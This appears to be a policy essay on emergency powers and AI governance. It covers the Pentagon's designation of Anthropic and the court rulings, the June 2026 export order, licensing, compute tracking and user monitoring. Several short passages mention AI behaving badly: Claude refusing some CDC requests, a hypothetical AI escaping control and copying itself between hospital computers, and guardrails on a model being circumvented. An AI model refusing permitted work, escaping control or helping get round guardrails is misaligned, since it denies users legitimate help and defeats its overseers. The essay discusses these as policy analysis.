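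Sunset clauses often fail to end emergency powers. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France's parliament extended a state of emergency six times. By the time it ended two years later, parliament had written several of its powers into ordinary law. Each vote gave opponents a chance to object, but legislators who fear blame for the next attack may renew a power regardless of the evidence.

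South Africa's constitution makes it harder to renew a state of emergency more than once. An emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members, and every later one needs 60%. A president whose party has a narrow majority can therefore extend an emergency once, but needs votes from other parties to keep extending it.

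Strict rules may also encourage leaders to ignore them. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when the constitution makes it easy to do so, but not more over political turmoil. Procedure may therefore matter least in the crises that most threaten a leader. A renewal rule would also need to cover decrees, or a president could issue them instead of declaring an emergency, as Argentina's did.

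### Why an AI emergency would be hard to close

By December 2026, no government appears to have declared a state of emergency over the danger of AI systems themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in a speech, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, but a senator's speech has no legal effect, and he was asking Congress for ordinary legislation. Trump's order of September 2026 on "super intelligence" changes no statute and imposes no obligations on private parties, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains.

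However, American presidents have applied emergency powers to AI by citing foreign threats. In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and used it to restrict American investment there. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. The proposal relied on an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, nearly nine years earlier.

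An emergency over AI itself would have no obvious end. A war can end with a surrender, and a pandemic fades as infections fall. If a government declared an emergency because AI models could find dangerous software flaws, the next year's models would probably be better at finding them, and people might still have copies of the older models. Officials could therefore truthfully say at every renewal that the original danger remained.

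The evidence would often be secret, and legislators who could not see it would have to trust the agency that wanted to keep its powers. The phone records programme lasted for years under similar secrecy. The agency could show the evidence to a few legislators and their technical staff, but this would help only if they were free to disagree with the agency in public.

Effective emergency controls would also remove much of the evidence that could show they were unnecessary, because a danger they contained would look much like a false alarm. Suppose legislators think there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that if it is, the yearly chance of a disaster is 10% without controls and 2% with them. After five years without a disaster, they should lower their estimate that the danger is real to about 37% if there were no controls, but only to about 47% if there were.

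Forethought warns that a government might also replace officials with AI during the emergency. Ending the emergency could then mean hiring and training people again. But AI companies have money and lawyers, so they could fight controls that cost them sales far more effectively than most people could fight a curfew. They would have less reason to oppose an emergency that kept smaller competitors out of the market.

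Not every AI emergency would have these problems. A government could declare one over a particular event, such as an AI system that had escaped its developer's control and was copying itself between hospitals' computers. Engineers could check whether they had removed the copies and repaired the flaws that let it spread. Legislators could write that test into the declaration and require a separate declaration and vote for the next incident.

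## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government can use security powers against an AI company without declaring an emergency. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" under two purchasing laws previously associated mostly with hostile or compromised suppliers. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. No American company had received the designation before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

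### From a contract dispute to a ban

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in California, recounts what followed in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave commercial customers, such as permission for offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out the two disputed uses. Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

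The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said that existing law was not written to address some of what AI made possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly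 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats implied conflicting views of Claude, as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

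Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. In a statement that Anthropic (2026) reproduced in its court petition, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. The formal designations followed in the first days of March.

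### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because it was fighting two designations. One rested on section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under that act can challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other designation rested on section 3252 of title 10, which covers military purchasing. Anthropic challenged that one before Lin, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

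Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from switching to another supplier by lawful means (Lin, 2026). The lawsuit was therefore about how far the government could go beyond ending its own contracts.

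On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. That rationale had relied on the idea that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after the Pentagon installed it. By August, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was about trust. Officials said they could not rely on Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models because it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

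Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. A company claiming retaliation must first show that its speech was a reason for the punishment. The government can still win by showing it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin thought officials' own conduct ruled out that defense. Days before the bans, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. Right after the bans, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract and told the company "we are very close here". By August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

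The government wanted Judge Lin to use a test that courts apply to public employees and contractors, which weighs the speaker's interest against the government's interest as an employer or customer. She held that the test did not apply and that Anthropic would win even if it did.

Her evidence seriously weakens the claim that officials feared deliberate sabotage, since they would not seek a contract with a company they suspected of it. It weakens less the more modest worry that Claude might refuse a lawful task at a bad moment, because a military can badly want a product and still object to the conditions attached to it.

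Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that the designation was arbitrary and exceeded the statute. She cancelled the designation, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. Anthropic lost on one broader claim, that the government's actions had violated the separation of powers.

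### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In the Washington appeal, No. 26-1049, however, the court refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision. The court joined the two petitions and rejected both on 25 September by two votes to one.

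Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and that he had not violated the act or the Constitution. Their reading depends on how the act defines a supply chain risk. Section 3252 refers to the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Section 4713 refers to "any person", and adds the words "otherwise manipulate" to sabotage and similar acts.

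The majority took those words to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to passages of the opinion in Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier could be a risk without any hostile intent. According to the National Law Review, the majority asked whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit functions the government considers necessary.

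This argument is sensible. If a targeting system stops working during a battle, the soldiers who depend on it are in the same danger whether its maker is a spy or a sincere pacifist. Congress also used broader language in section 4713 than in section 3252, and judges usually assume such differences are deliberate.

But sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, which come earlier in the same list, are hostile acts. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. Every software company arranges and controls how its product works, so the majority's reading could cover almost any supplier. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says this reading turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

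It is also unclear how Anthropic could manipulate a model it cannot access. The government's answer was that Anthropic could do so during training. Lawfare describes the government's concern that Anthropic might build guardrails into its products without disclosing them. The one incident that could support this concern occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought it malicious or even careless.

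Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the act's definition of a supply chain risk. She had already strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. At the same hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". As the government conceded in California, both descriptions apply to every large AI model, so only Anthropic's restrictions, or its speech about them, could explain why Hegseth singled out the company.

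The two courts disagreed about more than the wording of the statutes:

| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can create the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon's procedural errors matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
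| Result | Designation and wider bans cancelled | Designation upheld |

Different statutory definitions can explain why Anthropic was a supply chain risk in one court and not in the other, but not why the courts disagreed about retaliation, because the same First Amendment applies in both. They probably disagreed because they had different views of what Anthropic was punished for. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, and a customer can act on such a refusal. Lin thought officials were punishing the company for criticising them in public, and they had made this easier to believe by citing its behaviour in the press.

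The majority's treatment of procedure is harder to defend. Section 4713 normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond. The majority excused the Pentagon's shortcomings, reasoning that a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Anthropic did have months to make its case in negotiations. But the majority's reasoning would make a hearing unnecessary whenever the official has already made up his mind, which is when a company most needs the protection.

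The National Law Review advises contractors to treat the section 4713 order as binding, which means finding out where they use Claude in covered government work and removing it if officials tell them to. Because Lin cancelled Hegseth's wider ban, contractors can still do unrelated business with Anthropic. In October, the government's appeal against her March injunction was still pending.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a rehearing. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) says they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that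 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

### Who should control military AI

Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and they can remove a president whose wars they dislike, but they did not elect Amodei. If the Pentagon accepted his limits, it would have little basis for refusing the next supplier's limits, and commanders would have to plan around the policies of several companies. The limits are also vague. People disagree about when surveillance becomes mass surveillance, so a company that could interpret the phrase would have some power over military operations. A supplier with less attractive politics could use the same power to obstruct a lawful policy that most voters supported.

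Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agrees with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, and he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful military uses, because the armed forces then cannot be sure what they have bought.

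Lin's remark that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude is only a partial answer, because defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. The Pentagon could cancel its own contract and still depend on the model. Removing Claude from weapons and intelligence systems might require an order to contractors, but it would not require barring them from using Claude for tasks such as writing marketing emails, which is roughly what Hegseth tried to do.

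The opposing argument is that Hegseth used a security power to remove a private company's limit on the state. If AI replaces officials and analysts who might have refused an order, more of the resistance has to come from the few companies that train the models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from a large part of the economy. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business.

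Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors had never raised its concerns. Those vendors have presumably noticed Anthropic's exclusion, and they now have little reason to raise them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting the company. 149 former judges and a group of former service secretaries, the civilians who run the individual armed forces, also filed in support. One of the two disputed limits concerned surveillance of Americans, so it had little to do with fighting foreign enemies.

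Still, Anthropic's terms gave citizens weak protection. The company could not enforce them and would not have known if the Pentagon had broken them. The government could also turn to suppliers that imposed no such limits. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, the more secure remedy is for Congress to change the law, because "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever it had forbidden.

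The elected-control argument is strongest as a defence of the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers and decide what goes into its weapons. Anthropic did not deny that freedom, and almost nobody else in the dispute did either. The argument is much weaker as a defence of the boycott or of Trump's order to civilian agencies, which are the best evidence for the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. The designation under section 4713 falls between these two cases, which may be why judges who read the same history disagreed about it.

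None of this amounts to tyranny. Anthropic kept criticising the government, won in one court and lost by one vote in the other, in Washington. Four days after that loss, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence beside the president who had called his staff "Leftwing nut jobs". A less charitable interpretation of the signing is that Anthropic had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the White House while it was subject to the designation.

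### Safety limits as a security risk

Anthropic defended its two bans mainly on safety grounds, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for these uses. The government appealed to security, with Hegseth describing the company's limits as a threat because they might stop the military from using a tool it needed. In a January memorandum, he made "any lawful use" a standard contract term and promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism".

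The file that officials compiled to justify the designation includes an 88-page essay in which Amodei warns of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and calls for firm limits on how democracies use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In its evidence in California, Anthropic also acknowledged that models like Claude can behave in ways their trainers did not intend, especially when they act with little supervision. Anthropic saw this as a reason to keep the models away from lethal decisions, but for Katsas and Rao it helped to justify the government's distrust of the company as a supplier. A developer that speaks openly about its technology's dangers and flaws therefore risks giving officials material to use against it.

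The California case is also a rare example of outsiders testing a security claim. The claim about backdoor access concerned how a product worked, so Anthropic could give a judge evidence about it. The government's main argument failed within six months. If officials had cited secret intelligence about a foreign spy inside the company, Lin would have found the claim much harder to judge.

This dispute gives only limited support to the fear that AI safety will become an excuse for government power, because here the safety argument restrained the executive, and no official claimed to be protecting the public from Claude. The case is better evidence that loosely worded laws in general give officials wide power. The majority let the Pentagon treat a well-meaning domestic company as a supply chain risk because the statute's wording included "any person" and "otherwise manipulate". A safety law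 that let officials act against any "unacceptable risk" would give them at least as much discretion.

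## Powers that AI safety measures create, and how to limit them

One American regulation already relies on the phrase "unacceptable risk". In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that regulation against Anthropic, which then switched off two of its models for everyone. Officials were seriously worried that criminals or foreign spies would use the models to break into computers. But a measure strong enough to stop such people also gives somebody power over developers and their customers. Five measures come up repeatedly in debates about AI safety, and each creates a different power.

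| Measure | Harm it addresses | Power it creates | Possible abuse | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | Release of a model with dangerous abilities | Delaying a model and using it first | Holding up a critic's product, or using the model to spy | Published triggers, and release when time runs out |
| Licensing or registration | Reckless or unknown developers | Deciding who may offer AI | Political conditions on permission | Narrow criteria and appeal to a court |
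| Tracking computing power | Secret training of dangerous models | Knowing and controlling who can train models | Cutting off opponents or competitors | Checks that do not reveal what the chips compute |
| Monitoring of users | People preparing attacks with AI's help | Reading private conversations | Searching for dissidents | A short list of crimes, and warrants |
| Making AI reliably controllable | AI that acts against people's wishes | Commanding machines that always obey | Orders that human staff would refuse | Divided control over whose orders count |

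### Pre-release review under the June 2026 order

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a review of AI models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring that ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose.

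Formally, developers take part voluntarily, and this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, though this is standard in executive orders. A developer that disagrees with the NSA director therefore has no way to appeal under the order.

Ten days later, the government used a separate, compulsory power. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Mythos 5 was very good at exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version with extra guardrails for the public. As Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains, Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

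According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the Commerce Department's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on foreign military intelligence users. The regulation lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that its product will reach those users.

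Officials acted after Amazon found a way around Fable's guardrails, Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The officials said the method gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told legislators that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the government did not publish the evaluation.

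The department lifted the controls on 30 June. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

Critics with very different politics concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. The liberal Center for American Progress calls it an emerging system of de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June. They have a good case, since a developer that declines a review now knows that the government can also issue an export order. But the export order was not a punishment for refusing to take part, so it is only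 indirect evidence that the review is compulsory.

Officials completed the framework for the review in August and then kept it secret. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and who has seen it. According to Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), three sources told Axios that the review covers only closed models, that officials test them in secure environments, and that the developer's staff face limits on using a model during the 30 days.

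If that is correct, the review could make officials almost the only people able to use the country's best model for a month. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do so. A statute could let officials test a model but forbid them to use it in operations, and could require them to keep logs for a congressional committee.

Semafor's *View* columnist argues there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He says the review's real use is to give the government a head start, and that whatever the government learns about cyber weapons should stay private anyway. That justifies keeping test results secret, but it does not explain why a developer should be unable to find out whether the review covers its model.

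De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing AI models before release is reasonable, but asks officials to publish what triggers a review, even if they keep their assessment methods secret. Export regulations long stated the encryption key lengths that triggered controls, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review. De Mooy also wants written reasons, an appeal to another authority, annual statistics and a fixed period after which the developer may release the model. To delay a release for longer, officials would have to name the law that allows it.

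American courts have required something similar of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that reviewed films before release had to either approve a film within a short time or go to court itself and prove its case. Lawyers disagree about how far releasing a model counts as speech, but Congress could adopt the procedure either way. Officials would then bear the burden of delay, which fell entirely on Anthropic in June.

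There should also be rules for choosing partners. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations have early access, with no published criteria for joining them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the companies that have read the framework are large and that open-source developers were largely left out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners. The centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would be better at catching the NSA's technical mistakes than at resisting a political decision.

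The Commerce Department already has a testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it has become less independent. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found in November that the centre had no permanent head, no longer published its research and had a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. That closeness would also make it harder for the centre to publish findings that embarrass him.

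### Licences, registration and political content

A licence gives a developer permission to train or sell a model. Registration only requires the developer to identify itself and file information, but it works like a licence if officials can refuse the filing.

The power to refuse permission gives a government leverage over conduct unrelated to safety. In September 1972, President Richard Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating the Watergate break-in, would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. People with ties to Nixon were among those who then challenged the renewals for two of the company's Florida stations. The company kept both licences, partly because a commission with its own procedures made the decision.

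China registers generative AI through rules that combine technical safety with censorship. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures include ordinary protections for privacy and intellectual property and against discrimination, but they also require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert the state.

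A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turns these aims into tests. It lists 31 risks, eight of which concern violations of socialist values. Companies write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which are forbidden, and no more than 5% of a third set, which it should answer. Some questions in the third set are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass with a model that avoids politics altogether.

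*China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (*Financial Times*, 2024) reported that officials also put their own questions to companies' models, many about political topics and President Xi Jinping. This system gave every company a reason to build censorship into its product, though it did not stop the industry from growing, and Chinese regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The harm comes more from mixing political and technical criteria in one test than from registration, because an official can reject a model for its politics and call it unsafe. A legislature could prevent this by listing the permitted safety grounds in the statute and requiring officials to say which one a model failed.

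The EU's AI Act gives officials strong powers but sets out more of the procedure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The developer does not need approval before release. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

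| | United States, June 2026 | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | A classified level of cyber capability | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Before release | Up to 30 days of voluntary access | Security assessment and filing | Notification, but no approval |
| How officials can stop a model | Export controls | Suspending the service | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
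| Appeal | None in the order | None in the measures | A hearing, reassessment and the EU courts |

Chinese companies can in principle sue officials under general administrative law, but the courts answer to the Communist Party. In the EU, a developer has a right to comment before the Commission acts, can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months, and can challenge its decisions in courts whose judges it cannot dismiss. But those courts can be slow, and Google waited four years for the EU's General Court to rule on a competition fine from 2018. The Commission is the EU's executive, so the Act relies on courts rather than an independent regulator to check it.

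A regulator can also reduce its reach by limiting whom it regulates. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules for large frontier developers, rather than for particular models or uses. A handful of companies would have to show how they manage risk, and officials would have no authority over a student who adapts a model or a newspaper that uses one. This approach would make it harder to limit danger from smaller developers, and large ones might welcome rules that their competitors could not afford to follow.

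### Tracking computing power

Governments cannot review a model they do not know about. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, so officials could find large projects by tracking who owns or rents the chips.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the previous federal figure according to De Mooy, would affect very few people at first. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a realistic 40% of its top speed. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 29,000 of these chips running for 100 days, which is more than any hobbyist has.

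But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the amount needed had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, 450 chips could do what had taken 29,000. To catch the same dangerous model, officials would have to track universities and medium-sized companies as well as the largest companies, so surveillance would cover more people without anyone voting to extend it. De Mooy adds that developers can keep a training run just below a threshold or improve a model afterwards with little extra computing power. She therefore wants computing power to serve only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

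Whoever tracks chips could also learn companies' secrets or deny chips to people they dislike. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check for large training runs while revealing much less. Chips would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, and their owners would have to produce training records that matched the fingerprints. The fingerprints alone would not reveal the model or its data.

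Inspectors would need to check only a few chips. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 30,000 chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 100 of the company's chips would include at least one used in the run about 97% of the time. The scheme would miss data centres that inspectors did not know about, and existing chips would need new software or hardware to support it.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a way to pause AI chips that would be hard to use selectively. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests that industrial AI chips could need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, with at least one of the bodies not linked to the military. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could pause all the chips in an emergency but could not stop one company while letting another continue. He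 sees this as a last resort that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. A government could still secretly make chips that run without the signatures, which would give it a great advantage during a pause.

### Monitoring 100 million users

AI companies already watch for dangerous use. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it may refer a conversation to the police if its reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A government could require every provider to do the same and to report more kinds of threats.

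Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. An automated test flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. This produces 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,000 is a real threat. In general, if a share p of users are threats, and the test flags a share s of threats and f of other people, the share of alarms that are true is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). Police face scans have the same problem, but it is worse here because the targets are rarer.

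A second test could help a lot. If it had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would leave about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. A novelist writing about a poisoning might well set off both tests, because both would respond to the same words.

False alarms might also fail to deter a government. If an officer needed 30 minutes to read each flagged user's conversations, reviewing 100,000 false alarms would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 31 people. A state could easily pay that many officers, and they would read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people.

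The same test works far better for finding something common. Suppose a government uses it to look for criticism of the president instead of attack planning, and one million of the 100 million users are critics.

| What the test looks for | People who fit | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | 100 | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Criticising the president | 1 million | 990,000 | 99,000 | 91% |

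A monitoring system can be very effective for repression even if it is poor at its official purpose. Changing its purpose might only require giving the software a new instruction that users would never see.

For that reason, the most important limit is on what the system may look for. A law could name a few crimes, such as making biological weapons, and forbid searches for anything else. Providers could run the tests themselves and block dangerous answers without telling the police who asked. Officers would need a warrant to learn a user's name, and an independent inspector would check that no other categories had been added to the software. Providers would delete innocent people's flagged conversations within days.

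Companies can study misuse without reading individual conversations. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic uses to group conversations by topic and show its staff only summaries of groups large enough to hide any one person. The system could reveal a wave of fraud, but a lone attacker would be hard to find because very small groups are removed to protect individuals.

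Even a well-run monitoring system may make people avoid legitimate subjects. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that fewer people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance in 2013. People who ask an AI model about their illnesses, debts or politics might become cautious too, and nobody would count the questions they decided not to ask.

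### The alignment trap

The other four measures give officials power over people who make or use AI. Research on controllable AI instead strengthens whoever gives the AI its orders. Some writers on AI safety call this the "alignment trap" (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend).

Some people think researchers should keep their methods for controlling AI private, as many of them already want for research that makes AI more capable. They argue that disloyal or badly coordinated staff can protect citizens from a ruler. AI that reliably follows instructions removes that protection, so it makes a government more dangerous if its leaders mean harm, even if no AI system escapes human control. They also argue that controllable AI is easier to sell, so safety research may bring more investment and faster progress.

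The main reply is that AI nobody can control would not protect against tyranny. If it were capable enough to run a state, power would pass from the ruler to the AI, and citizens would be no more able to vote out the AI than the ruler. If it were merely unreliable, it would be no more likely to disobey unjust orders than just ones, unlike human soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd and know what they are refusing. If a fifth of a president's robot soldiers ignored his order to surround the legislature, a fifth might also ignore a court's order to return to barracks.

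Keeping AI control methods secret would probably concentrate power further. If only a few laboratories knew how to control powerful AI, they and the governments close to them would have the most reliable systems, and nobody outside could check whose orders those systems put first. It would make more sense to distinguish between kinds of research, because methods that reveal a model's hidden loyalties help auditors and legislatures as well as developers, while methods that only make a model more obedient mainly help whoever commands it.

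An AI system needs more than controllability to be safe. Its developer also has to decide who may instruct it, what it will refuse to do for them and who can change those rules. Any change could require approval from several people in different institutions, so that a president could not rewrite the rules alone. This would protect citizens from one ambitious leader, but not from a group of officials and executives who all agree.

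### What would have shortened the June shutdown

The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count. It is a useful test of proposed limits on safety powers, because officials could point to a plausible danger and used a law that Congress had passed.

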